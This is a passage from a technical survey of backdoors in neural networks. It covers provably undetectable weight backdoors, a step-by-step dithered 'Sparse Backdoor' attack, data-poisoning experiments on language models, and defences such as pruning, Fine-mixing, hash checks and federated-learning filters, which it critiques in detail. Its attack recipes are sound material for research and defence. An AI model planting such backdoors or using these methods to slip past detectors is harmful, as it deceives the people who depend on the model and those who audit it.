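The attacker draws each neuron's weights from the spiked distribution instead and keeps the secret direction s as a key. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a multiple of s to the input. With the numbers above, an ordinary input of length 1 gives each neuron a sum with variance 1, and the average output is about 0.40. Adding 2s to the input raises the variance to about 1 + 2² × 1.6 = 7.4 and the average output to 1.09. In a clean network, the same addition gives a variance of 5 and an average output of 0.89. If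 the threshold is 1, the trigger works only in the backdoored network.

Each neuron's weights are one list in the sparse PCA problem, so an efficient detector for this backdoor would solve that problem. If a clean network and a backdoored one were generated from the same random numbers, they would differ in only half a million of their 100 million weights, typically by about 0.04 standard deviations each.

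The network is close to useless as a classifier because nearly all ordinary inputs give an average near 0.40. Goldwasser and colleagues present it as a demonstration and did not try to optimise it. The proof also covers only the weights as the attacker draws them, and the researchers left open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

The main construction uses cosines instead of the ReLU function, and its security depends on the difficulty of lattice problems, which also underlie modern cryptography. Adding the key to an input reverses the sign of every feature and therefore the answer. The attacker runs the standard training algorithm on the user's own data and tampers only with the random numbers, so checking that the trainer followed the algorithm could expose the attack only if the check also covered the source of randomness. One weakness is that anyone who sees an input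 with and without the trigger can learn the key by subtracting one from the other.

A third construction adds a circuit that checks for a valid digital signature in the input. Without the signing key, nobody can efficiently find an input on which the altered model differs from the original, even with access to all the weights. But Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide the circuit, so an inspector could notice it.

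### Masking a signal in a trained model

These proofs depend on knowing the distribution of clean weights, but a trained network's weights have no known distribution to compare a suspect network with. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (May 2026) creates one by adding random noise, called dither, to the weights. Its attack, Sparse Backdoor, adds a planted signal and dither to a trained image classifier. The proof compares the result with a copy that received only the dither.

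The attack changes the fully connected layers at the end of the network:

1. Choose a secret direction s for the numbers that reach these layers. Optimise a faint pattern of pixels that shifts those numbers along s, whatever the image.
2. Select some rows of the layer's weight matrix, where each row holds the weights for one output. Change each selected row from w to w + η + ξs. Here η is dither with variance τ² in every weight, and ξ is a random number with variance σ².
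3. If another layer follows, use the outputs with the largest positive ξ to define its secret direction, and repeat step 2.
4. In the last layer, give the largest ξ to the attacker's class, so that the trigger raises its logit the most.

The ResNet-18 and the vision transformer in the experiments each have only one such layer. In a ten-class ResNet-18, the attack alters only the last layer, changing all 5,120 of its weights out of about 11 million in the network.

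The proof uses a game in which a referee tosses a coin to decide whether to send the defender the dithered copy or the backdoored model. The defender has white-box access and the data, knows how the attack works, and must say which model it received. The attack counts as undetectable if every efficient defender's advantage over random guessing shrinks to zero as the layers become wider.

This matters only if the dithered copy is clean. The researchers argue that it is, because a class that leads by at least γ still wins if the dither moves every logit by less than γ/2. In their ResNet-18 models, the average lead was between 6.6 and 8.1, and the dither moved the logits by no more than 0.27 on 99% of images. The copy was a very close but not exact match for the original, giving the same answer on 97.17% to 99.97% of test images, depending on the network and dataset.

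The reduction is short. Take t lists from the sparse PCA problem, multiply them by τ, and add them to t rows of the original weights. If the lists are pure noise, the result is exactly the dithered copy. If they contain a spike of strength

θ = σ² / τ²

the result is exactly the backdoored model. Any detector that can tell the two models apart can therefore tell the two kinds of list apart. Giving the detector the original weights makes no difference to this argument, because whoever builds the test model already has them. For several layers, the proof replaces one layer at a time and adds up the advantages.

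The noise ratio θ must also grow more slowly than k√(log d / t), where d is the number of weights in a row. This limit comes from the check of single positions. A spike raises the variance at each of its k positions by θ/k of the dither's variance. Chance alone produces deviations of up to about 2√(log d / t) among the d positions, so the check fails if θ/k is well below that.

### Nine configurations

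The researchers attacked three kinds of network on three datasets, with ten models for each combination. GTSRB contains images of traffic signs in 43 classes, and SVHN contains images of house numbers. The last column gives attack success after 20 rounds of fine-tuning on a few hundred clean images.

| Dataset and network | Original accuracy | Backdoored accuracy | Attack success | After fine-tuning |
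|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional network | 80.2% | 74.1% | 99.5% | over 99% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8% | 78.3% | 93.5% | 40.3% |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | 97.5% | 97.3% | 99.6% | over 99% |
| SVHN, small convolutional network | 91.1% | 85.2% | 75.5% | 71.1% |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3% | 85.2% | 80.4% | 3.1% |
| SVHN, vision transformer | 96.9% | 95.5% | 95.5% | 63.6% |
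| GTSRB, small convolutional network | 88.7% | 80.8% | 75.0% | 4.9% |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4% | 87.4% | 60.8% | 21.9% |
| GTSRB, vision transformer | 98.0% | 97.6% | 70.8% | 56.2% |

Fine-tuning nearly removed the backdoor in two configurations and had almost no effect in three. On traffic signs, the attack's success rate varied widely between models, with a standard deviation of 24 to 29 percentage points. On house numbers, the trigger already fooled the unaltered small network 28.6% of the time, so some of the attack's success there doesn't come from the weight changes.

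Three detectors were tested on distinguishing the backdoored models from the dithered copies: Neural Cleanse; FeatureRE, which looks for a trigger's effect on the network's internal features; and UNICORN, which searches pixels and features together. Their mean distinguishing advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, respectively, or 0.12 overall. These averages ignore the direction of each gap, so random guessing would also score above zero. With ten models of each kind, a detector that flagged 30% of models at random would average about 0.16.

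In the pooled counts, Neural Cleanse flagged 30 of 90 backdoored models and 31 of 90 dithered copies, and FeatureRE flagged 29 and 28. UNICORN flagged 28 and 15, a difference that may reflect a small real advantage. All three detectors search for triggers by running the model, so these results provide little evidence about outlier analysis of the weights.

### Is the dithered copy the right comparison?

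The theorem compares the backdoored model with a dithered copy that nobody would normally publish. Both differ from the published original in thousands of places, so a defender who has the original can tell that someone has altered the weights just by comparing file hashes.

The researchers defend their choice by arguing that what a model does makes it clean or backdoored, regardless of how it was made. A sound detector should therefore classify the dithered copy as clean, because it behaves like the original. If the detector can't distinguish the copy from the backdoored model, it must either miss the backdoor or wrongly flag the copy. They add that cryptographers often prove impossibility by constructing this kind of counterexample.

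*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, also from May 2026, objects that this is a strong assumption because the reference is no longer a naturally occurring distribution of weights. In practice, a repository could reject every model that contains unexplained Gaussian noise. This would produce false alarms on dithered copies, but honest publishers have little reason to upload those.

Calling the model a fine-tune would not explain the noise either. Khilar found that honest fine-tuning changes weights in strongly patterned ways, so a weight difference that looks like pure noise in a few rows would be odd. The theorem is more relevant when the defender has no original to compare against. Even then, it doesn't rule out a test that detects dithered weights in general, because such a test would flag both models in the game.

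### Does the proof apply to networks of this size?

The guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as the layers grow without limit and gives no figure for any particular width. It is also weaker than the usual cryptographic guarantee, in which a longer key makes the attacker's risk extremely small. The planted clique conjecture states only that a detector's advantage tends to zero, without giving a rate.

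For the simplest tests to fail, the noise ratio θ/k has to stay well below √(log d / t). The table compares these two quantities for the experiments, where the ratios are far from that range.

| Network | Weights per row (d) | Rows changed (t) | θ/k in the experiments | √(log d / t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 4,096 | 39 | 128 to 512 | 0.46 |
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 10 | 419 to 1,164 | 0.79 |
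| Vision transformer | 384 | 10 | 337 to 660 | 0.77 |

The researchers argue that θ/k doesn't systematically increase with width, so it is compatible with the theorem. But they measured three different architectures, each at a single width, so they can't check a condition on growth with width.

At these ratios, a defender with the original weights could distinguish a backdoored model from a dithered copy with one singular value decomposition of the weight difference, although this task is hard according to the theorem. In ResNet-18, θ is at least 419 × 22, or about 9,200, so σ is at least 96 times τ. The largest singular value of the weight difference would typically be about 300τ for a backdoored model and 26τ for a dithered copy.

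The secret direction in the experiments was also less random than in the proof. To make the trigger stronger, the researchers chose a direction to which the network already responds well, then described it in a rotated set of coordinates where it is sparse. They argue that the optimisation finds a different direction each time. But a defender has the same image encoder and can run the same optimisation, so the proof depends on how unpredictable the result is.

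Clean accuracy provides another test. Dither alone lowered it by at most 0.24 points in any configuration, but the backdoored ResNet-18 lost 8.5 points on CIFAR-10 because of the planted signal. The features of clean images should have almost no component along the secret direction, but in this model that component averaged 27% of the features' length. With σ at least 96 times τ, the signal typically shifts a clean logit at least 25 times as far as the dither does. In theory, this fraction vanishes as layers widen, but for a random direction with k = √d it shrinks only as d^(−1/4). Reducing it to 5% would require rows of 160,000 weights.

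The defender in the game has data and may use it to measure a model's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the dithered ResNet-18 copies had an average accuracy of 86.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and the backdoored models averaged 78.3%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. If both sets of accuracies follow bell curves, flagging every model below 84% would catch about 91% of the backdoored models and almost none of the copies. This would give the defender an advantage of 0.9, compared with 0.3 for the best of the three detectors.

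Outside the game, the test is less useful because the defender must know what accuracy to expect, and an attacker who publishes a new model can truthfully describe it as 78% accurate. The test also fails on vision transformers, which lost only 0.2 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning might help detect the backdoor in the other networks. On house numbers, the backdoored ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 85.2% to 92.9% after one pass over about 730 images. A clean model with poor accuracy might improve quickly too, so a defender would first have to measure how often that happens.

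### Amplifying a direction the network already has

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* does not use dither. It starts from the idea that any network that separates two classes must have an internal direction leading from one to the other. The attacker amplifies such a direction instead of adding a new one.

The researchers add an extra layer before the output and train the network normally. They then fit a straight boundary between the layer's responses to a source class, such as ships, and a target class, such as trucks. The secret direction runs at right angles to this boundary, and they keep only the largest 10% of its entries. They multiply the layer's weights by a matrix that stretches the layer's output along that direction, then merge the layer into the output layer so that the architecture looks normal. They also optimise a faint trigger that pushes images of the source class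 along the stretched direction.

They conjecture that, for suitable settings, no practical test can tell the resulting weights from ordinary ones, even if the defender knows the strength of the spike and can estimate its direction. Trained weights already contain strong directions, so an unusually strong one could just as well be something the network learned. A proof would need a mathematical description of trained weights, which nobody has. The conjecture also assumes that the defender has no clean model and can't train one.

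A defender may have a test even under those conditions. If the weights in a 512-wide layer have a variance of 1/512, the spike of 0.1 used in the experiments stretches the output along the secret direction by √(1 + 0.1 × 512), or about sevenfold. A defender could fit the same kind of boundary between every pair of classes, which is 45 pairs for ten classes, and check whether the model responds unusually strongly along one of them. The researchers don't report trying this. Weaker spikes would be harder to detect but are also less effective. In one ResNet-18 that classified blood cells, attack success fell from 97% with a spike of 0.1 to 88% with 0.025 and 24% with 0.01.

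The researchers tested the attack on 16 pairs of classes and also showed the same triggered images to the clean models. On average, the trigger worked 93% of the time on the backdoored models and 53% on the clean ones. The table shows attack success for some of the pairs after three defences, which were allowed to reduce clean accuracy by up to 5%.

| Network and classes | Clean model | Backdoored model | After pruning | After clipping | After noise |
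|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ship to truck | 33% | 93% | 93% | 92% | 85% |
| ResNet-18, basophil to eosinophil (blood cells) | 19% | 96% | 100% | 73% | 89% |
| ResNet-18, erythroblast to basophil (blood cells) | 49% | 90% | 66% | 54% | 55% |
| ResNet-18, lymphocytes to debris (tissue) | 27% | 88% | 99% | 35% | 68% |
| Vision transformer, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Vision transformer, fat to background (tissue) | 96% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
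| Vision transformer, lymphocyte to monocyte (blood cells) | 25% | 98% | 44% | 78% | 71% |

For cars and fat tissue, the adversarial example is already effective without the altered weights, which add only four points. The high survival rates for those pairs are therefore weak evidence that the backdoor is robust.

Comparison with clean models also makes clipping, which limits how large any weight can be, look more effective than the researchers' conclusion suggests. It brought two of the ResNet-18 pairs to within eight points of the clean model's rate, whereas the researchers conclude that none of the defences neutralises the attack without making the model unusable. For ships and trucks, none of the three defences had much effect. Neural Cleanse found none of the 16 backdoors, as expected for triggers that work on only one class.

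### Hiding from unlimited computing power

Sparse PCA hides a spike only from defenders with limited computing power. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Networks* (Khilar, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) constructs backdoors for a class of deep feedforward networks that even a defender with unlimited computing power can't detect from the weights. Such a result would hold even if someone found an efficient algorithm for the planted clique problem.

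A defender with unlimited computing power could check whether a network has any trigger. If that check can't separate backdoored networks from clean ones, nearly all the clean networks must have equally effective triggers too, and the attacker's advantage is knowing one of them.

Another way to hide a backdoor is obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that nobody can work out how it operates. Goldwasser and colleagues doubted that the standard form, indistinguishability obfuscation, would be enough on its own. It guarantees only that two programs with identical behaviour look alike after rewriting, and a backdoored model behaves differently from a clean one on triggered inputs. Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) nevertheless used it to build a backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space*, they convert a network into a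 Boolean circuit, add the backdoor using cryptographic tools, and convert the result back into a network. The method applies to any network, including language models, but such obfuscation is still too slow for practical use, and they did not demonstrate the attack on a real model.

### Backdoors installed by training

In all these constructions, the attacker directly writes a secret into the weights or the random numbers. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who relies on poisoned training data can't get the same protection.

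A trigger can be treated as a rule that sorts inputs into triggered and ordinary ones. To poison the data, an attacker labels examples according to this rule and trains a model on them. If the backdoor works, the model misbehaves on new triggered inputs and behaves normally on others, so anyone can tell which inputs are triggered by watching the model's output. The model has therefore learned the rule from labelled examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it equally well. It follows that poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can affect the weights only through the labels.

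Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by its own secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024, and the list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggered examples, the backdoored models applied the easy rule to new lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. On the hard rule, both the attacker's and the defender's models scored about 50%, which is chance. The attacker's models had partly memorised their training examples but had not learned the rule.

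The argument applies to Garg and colleagues' dense attack, because the trigger influences the weights only through the training examples and the limit on each weight doesn't depend on the trigger. It doesn't apply to Sparse Backdoor or other direct edits. Khilar describes recovering trigger words from fine-tuned weights as a practical example of Kaneko's claim.

However, Kaneko's result is about reconstructing the trigger rule, not detecting that a model has a backdoor. It also assumes that the defender has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which most defenders don't have.

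One experiment tested whether a defender could obtain labelled examples from the model itself. The trigger was a set of one to ten phrases that all had to appear together. The defender used an existing search method, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers, and labelled each one by checking whether the model misbehaved. With one or two phrases, this worked as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten, most attempts failed even with 10,000 examples.

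## Which defences work without finding the backdoor?

A backdoor may still be removable even if it is provably undetectable. A defender can take the same precautions with every downloaded model, as long as they do little harm to clean models. Some precautions keep altered files out, while others damage any backdoor a model may contain, usually with some loss of accuracy on clean inputs.

### Checking the file

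Changing even one bit of a file changes its hash completely, so comparing hashes reveals a weight change of 0.0005 as easily as a change of 5. Dumford and Scheirer suggest periodically recomputing a model's hash and comparing it with a stored one. This would expose an intruder who edits a model on the machine where it runs, the case they studied, or one who swaps the file on a download server.

Checking a model file's hash against the original's could fail in at least three ways. Some systems randomly change weights or switch off neurons while running, to measure how reliable the model's answers are. If this alters the stored file, the hash never matches. An intruder who controls the operating system can also point the hashing program to a preserved copy of the original file. If the defender uses a weak hash function such as MD5 or SHA-1, the attacker might find weight changes that plant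 the backdoor without changing the hash.

A weak hash matters most when the publisher is the attacker. Weaknesses in MD5 and SHA-1 let someone create two different files with the same hash, but matching the hash of somebody else's file is much harder. A dishonest publisher could prepare a clean model and a backdoored one with the same hash, send the clean one to an auditor and give users the other.

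A stored hash doesn't help if the attacker can replace it along with the file. A digital signature makes such a replacement detectable. The publisher signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A provenance record adds signed statements about how the publisher made the model, such as which earlier model and data they used.

A valid signature proves that the file is the one the key's owner published, but not that the owner was honest. An attacker who uploads a backdoored copy under a similar name can sign it with their own key, and the signature will be valid. Reese and colleagues recommend provenance checks only alongside other safeguards, such as filtering inputs and monitoring the model in use.

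Hong and colleagues suggest a stronger guarantee, a cryptographic proof that the trainer followed the user's prescribed procedure exactly. They consider this difficult at present because hardware arithmetic varies slightly between runs, which makes even honest training hard to reproduce. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers used in training, since an attacker can hide a backdoor there too.

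### Fine-tuning and pruning

The simplest way to attack an unknown backdoor is to train the suspect model further on clean examples, but the results vary enormously. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, fine-tuned seven backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers on 500 clean images. The average attack success rate fell from 98.7% to 36.1%, and clean accuracy fell by 1.6 points. One backdoor dropped to 0.4%, while another stayed at 99.99%. (These rates leave out images that already belong to the target class, so a clean model would score close to zero instead of 10%.)

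*Fine-Pruning* (2018) explains why training can miss a backdoor. Many backdoors use neurons that stay inactive on clean inputs. The gradient for an inactive neuron's weights is zero, so training on clean inputs leaves those weights as they were. The defender therefore removes such neurons first:

1. Run the model on clean examples and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
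2. Prune neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy falls below a chosen limit.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network on clean data.

On a speech-recognition model, this defence cut attack success from 77% to 2% and lowered clean accuracy only from 99.0% to 98.8%. Fine-tuning alone left attack success at 43.5%.

A backdoor spread across many weights leaves the defender fewer idle neurons to remove, because it also uses neurons that are active on clean inputs. *Fine-Pruning* also tested a backdoor in a speech model that shared neurons with the model's normal function. Pruning alone was of little use because it damaged the model's accuracy along with the backdoor. Fine-tuning alone cut attack success from 78% to 52%, and pruning followed by fine-tuning cut it to zero. Sharing neurons makes the backdoor easier to remove by fine-tuning, because clean inputs activate the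 shared neurons and training can therefore change them.

How much fine-tuning changes the backdoor depends on the data. In the 10,000-feature example, each training step can move the target row only along the defender's clean inputs. If fine-tuning restores the row's original logits on 500 random clean inputs, it cancels only the part of the attacker's change that those inputs cover. This removes about 5% (500/10,000) of the change's effect, so the trigger still raises the logit by 4.75 instead of 5. Fine-tuning should work better if triggered inputs resemble clean ones by the time they reach the layer, or if the defender has far more data.

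### Pruning the neurons that stand out

*Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models* (2021) introduced a way to choose which neurons to prune by their sensitivity instead of their activity. The defender searches for disturbances to the neurons that make the model err, much as BAN later did to expose backdoors, and prunes the neurons most sensitive to them. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, this reduced average attack success from 98.7% to 18.2% and clean accuracy by 1.5 points. In three of the seven cases, however, both figures are identical to those for a different defence, so the table may contain copying errors.

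Zheng and colleagues' own method applies outlier analysis to the weights and needs no data. It examines channels, the groups of weights that each produce one output of a convolutional layer. A small trigger has to change a backdoor channel's output a lot, so such a channel should have a high Lipschitz constant, which here is the most the output can change per unit of change in the image.

The exact constant is hard to compute, but an upper limit is easy. It is the largest singular value of the channel's own weights, multiplied by the largest singular value of every earlier layer. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in a layer, so the defender can ignore them and prune channel k if

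σ(Wₖ) > μ + u · s

Here σ(Wₖ) is the largest singular value of the channel's weights, and μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of those values across the layer. On CIFAR-10, with u set to 3 (the common z-score rule), average attack success fell from 98.7% to 2.8% and clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points. The calculation took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. The best value of u varies between networks, though. For VGG-16 it was about 9, which didn't work for the other architectures.

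This rule would probably miss a small dense change. For a single row of weights, the largest singular value is the row's norm, which the attack in the running example barely changes. A defender who lowered u far enough to prune the row would also prune a large part of the layer.

### Resetting weights to trusted values

If the suspect model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, the defender has trusted values for every weight, but restoring them all would erase the fine-tuning. In *Fine-mixing*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022) keep a random share of the suspect model's weights, reset the rest to those of the public model, and then fine-tune the mixture on a little clean data.

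Resetting randomly chosen weights works unusually well against a dense change. If the defender resets a random 80% of the target row in the running example, about 80% of the attacker's 10,000 small contributions disappear, and the rise in the logit falls from 5 to about 1. A backdoor that depended on one weight would have a one-in-five chance of surviving intact. The reset also shrinks the useful changes from fine-tuning, so the defender has to train the mixture afterwards.

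Word embeddings need separate treatment because a small clean dataset may not contain the trigger word, and training then leaves its embedding alone. Zhang and colleagues give each word i a score,

‖δᵢ‖ / log(max(fᵢ, 20))

where δᵢ is the change in its embedding and fᵢ is how often it occurs in ordinary text. A trigger word occurs far more often in poisoned data than in ordinary text, so its embedding moves too far for so rare a word. In one model, the trigger scored 0.44 and every other word scored below 0.1. The defender resets the 200 highest-scoring words without having to decide which of them, if any, is the trigger.

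The researchers tested the full method on BERT, a widely used language model, with 64 clean sentences. Across seven attacks on a sentiment task, it reduced average attack success from 100% to 16.6%, while clean accuracy fell from 91.7% to 89.5%. Fine-tuning and fine-pruning left attack success at 100% for all seven. Training the original BERT on the same 64 sentences would have given only 76.1% accuracy, so the suspect model was still worth using.

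Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence against logit anchoring, an attack that keeps the backdoored model's outputs close to the original's. The defence reduced the attack's success rate to 16.2% and lowered accuracy by 2.3 points. Backdoors were generally easier to remove when the attacker had added them through small changes to a clean fine-tuned model than when the attacker had trained BERT on poisoned data from the start. With a trigger word in film reviews, 9.1% of attacks still succeeded in the first case and 66.2% in the second.

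On tasks that compare two sentences, Fine-mixing lowered accuracy by about ten points and sometimes barely worked as a defence. One backdoor still succeeded 88.7% of the time when the defence used 64 clean examples, and 37.8% of the time when it used 512. *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel* (2023) improved on Fine-mixing by selecting the weights to purify instead of picking them at random. It ranks its own approach first, followed by Fine-mixing, fine-pruning and plain fine-tuning.

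### Clipping, noise and rounding

Clipping can remove a backdoor that depends on a few extreme weights, but the handcrafted backdoors of Hong and colleagues have no such weights. When the researchers clipped those models until clean accuracy fell by 5%, the backdoors still succeeded at least 86% of the time.

A dense change also produces no extreme weights to clip. Suppose the defender in the running example clips the row at one standard deviation, which alters almost a third of the weights. The clipped weights lose the attacker's contribution, so the trigger raises the logit by 3.4 instead of 5. But ordinary logits also shrink, to about 72% of their usual size, so the trigger is nearly as powerful relative to them as before.

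Adding noise to the weights is no more promising. Noise as large as the weights, with a standard deviation of 0.01, typically shifts the row's logit by 1, which is enough to obscure its ordinary variation but not the trigger's shift of 5. To match the trigger, the noise would have to be five times as large as the weights. *Fine-Pruning* suggests adding noise before fine-tuning. It points out that enough noise must erase any backdoor, because the defender would then be training from scratch, but does not specify how much is enough.

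Rounding the weights again is unlikely to help either, because it usually preserves nearly all of a dense change's effect, as the earlier 4-bit calculation showed.

### Twelve attacks and one designed to resist removal

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* compared 12 attacks with 17 defences. Many of the attacks hide their triggers in the image or make triggered inputs look normal inside the network. Each of the 12 attacks failed against at least one defence that changes the model's weights. The table gives averages calculated from the CIFAR-10 results for these attacks, alongside the results for the study's own attack, Grond.

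| Defence | Clean accuracy, 12 attacks | Attack success, 12 attacks | Clean accuracy, Grond | Attack success, Grond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.4% | 98.8% | 93.4% | 98.0% |
| Fine-tuning | 91.4% | 42.7% | 91.8% | 94.3% |
| Fine-pruning | 92.5% | 56.3% | 93.1% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 91.5% | 15.8% | 91.4% | 94.0% |
| Pruning channels by Lipschitz bound | 91.4% | 22.7% | 93.3% | 87.9% |
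| FT-SAM | 91.6% | 5.4% | 92.0% | 80.1% |

FT-SAM, a form of fine-tuning that reduces unusually large weight norms, was the most effective defence against the 12 attacks, lowering the success rate of each to 24% or less. The other methods' results varied widely between attacks, which is not visible in their averages. Pruning by Lipschitz bound nearly removed nine backdoors but left two others with success rates above 97%. It also left the backdoor from BadNets, the original patch attack, at 49%, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reduced a BadNets backdoor to 1.4% on the same dataset and type of network. A single published success rate is therefore a poor guide to how well a defence will work.

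To find out why removal works, the researchers measured how much the trigger changed each neuron's output. In the established attacks, a few neurons reacted far more strongly than the rest. Setting those neurons' weights to zero removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high for the ten attacks tested this way. Grond had few such neurons, and pruning the most sensitive ones also lowered clean accuracy. Adding noise failed against Grond too. The strongest setting reduced a Grond model's clean accuracy from 94.2% to 84.3%, while attack success stayed above 99%.

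Spreading the backdoor over more neurons seems to account for most of Grond's resistance. On one network, FT-SAM cut attack success to 2.4% when the researchers left out the part of the attack that spreads the backdoor, but only to 92.0% when they included it.

A dense change wouldn't necessarily resist removal as well, because a change spread over many weights can still be concentrated in a few neurons. In the running example, thousands of tiny weight changes all feed one neuron, which then reacts strongly to the trigger. A defender couldn't identify that neuron from its weights, but might be able to by testing how neurons respond. Neither Grond nor any of the 12 attacks limits how far each weight can move, so the study doesn't settle whether such a change would survive these defences.

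Reese and colleagues concluded in January 2026 that complete removal is still unsolved. The methods in the TrojAI programme reduced the threat, but a defender could not be certain that a repaired model was clean. A later finding supports this caution. Other triggers still worked after BAN's repair step, even though a test with only the original trigger would have made the repair look successful.

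### Correcting the answers instead of the weights

Goldwasser, who co-wrote the 2022 proofs that some backdoors are undetectable, later worked on removing backdoors without detecting them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that queries the suspect model and combines its outputs so that an attacker can't control the result. The defence doesn't inspect or repair the model's weights.

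The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose a program adds whole numbers, wrapping around at n, and is wrong on a random 15% of inputs. To find x + y, the user picks a random number u, uses the program to compute x + u and y − u, and then uses it again to add the two results. All three answers are right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with new values of u and taking the most common result makes an error very unlikely, although the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

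The researchers apply this to models that predict a number, starting with the case in which the true answer is close to a linear function of the inputs. The user wants a prediction for an input x* that the attacker may have chosen. The procedure is:

1. Pick a random point x from the range of possible inputs.
2. Pick a second point on the line that runs from x* through x, in such a way that this point, taken on its own, is also a random input.
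3. Ask the suspect model for its predictions at both points, and extend the straight line through them back to x*.
4. Repeat many times and take the median.

The model is accurate on nearly all inputs, so it is usually accurate at both random points, even if the attacker has corrupted its predictions at x* and everywhere nearby. Randomised smoothing, a common defence against adversarial examples, lacks this protection because it averages predictions at points close to x*, and an attacker can corrupt all of those predictions without noticeably reducing the model's overall accuracy.

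The number of questions doesn't grow with the number of inputs, and the user needs no labelled data. However, the method magnifies small errors in the model's predictions. In high dimensions, nearly all random points lie close to the boundary, so the two points are usually close together and far from x*. Extending a line through them multiplies any error by roughly n, the number of inputs. To guarantee an error of at most δ, the basic theorem requires the suspect's usual error to be at most δ/(20n), or δ/200,000 for a model with 10,000 inputs. If the noise in the true labels is harmless, a refined version reduces the factor from about n to n^0.9, which is about 4,000 instead of 10,000 for the same model, ignoring constants.

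Goldwasser and colleagues also show how to replace a whole model when each input is a random string of +1s and −1s. Any function of such a string is a weighted sum of products of its entries. The researchers assume that the true labels are close to a function in which every product that appears has a weight of at least τ. A suspect model that is accurate enough on average must then give each of those products a weight of at least τ/2, whatever else the attacker has done. The defender finds the products by querying the model with a standard algorithm, then estimates their weights from clean labelled data. The new model is statistically almost identical to one made without the attacker. The method works for functions such as shallow decision trees, and in some cases it takes fewer resources than training a new model.

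These guarantees hold only if the suspect model is accurate on average and the true labels have the assumed structure. The defender can check the first condition with a modest number of labelled examples, but usually has to assume the second. The researchers prove that no method of this kind can work for every distribution of data, so some such assumption is unavoidable.

How the attacker changed the weights makes no difference, so spreading small changes across many weights to avoid detection doesn't help the attacker. But recognising photographs and understanding text are far from linear. For polynomials, which can describe more complicated relationships, the error grows roughly as a power of n that increases with the polynomial's degree. Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could one day protect real models.

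### Backdoors that arrive as updates

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data. Each sends its weight changes to a central server, which averages them and sends out the new model. A malicious participant can submit weight changes that plant a backdoor. The server can't inspect anyone's data, but it can compare each participant's weight changes with the others'.

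Krum is one of the best-known filters for this purpose. If the server receives n updates and expects at most f of them to be malicious, Krum scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The server then uses only the update with the lowest score, so it can't choose one that is far from all the others.

However, honest updates also differ widely from one another, because the participants have different data. Suppose the honest changes to the 10,000 weights in the running example vary independently, with a standard deviation of 0.0005. Each honest update is typically an ℓ2 distance of 0.05 from the average. A coordinated shift of 0.00025 in every weight has an ℓ2 size of 0.025, so it fits within the normal spread, yet it raises the logit on the triggered input by 2.5. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) showed that changes within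 the normal spread of updates can get past Krum and similar filters, and that attackers can use them to plant backdoors.

Another defence limits each participant's influence without trying to identify the attacker. The server scales down any update whose ℓ2 norm exceeds a set limit, averages the results and adds random noise. With 100 participants and a limit of 0.05, one attacker can raise the logit by at most 0.05 per round, because averaging divides the effect by 100, so reaching 5 would take at least 100 rounds.

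Noise does little to stop such a steady push. If the server adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.0005 to every weight in each round, the noise typically shifts the logit by 0.05 per round, as much as the attacker does. But the noise raises the logit in some rounds and lowers it in others, so after 100 rounds its total effect is typically only 0.5, compared with the attacker's 5. Whether the attacker's total reaches 5 depends on how often the attacker takes part and how quickly honest training undoes the change.
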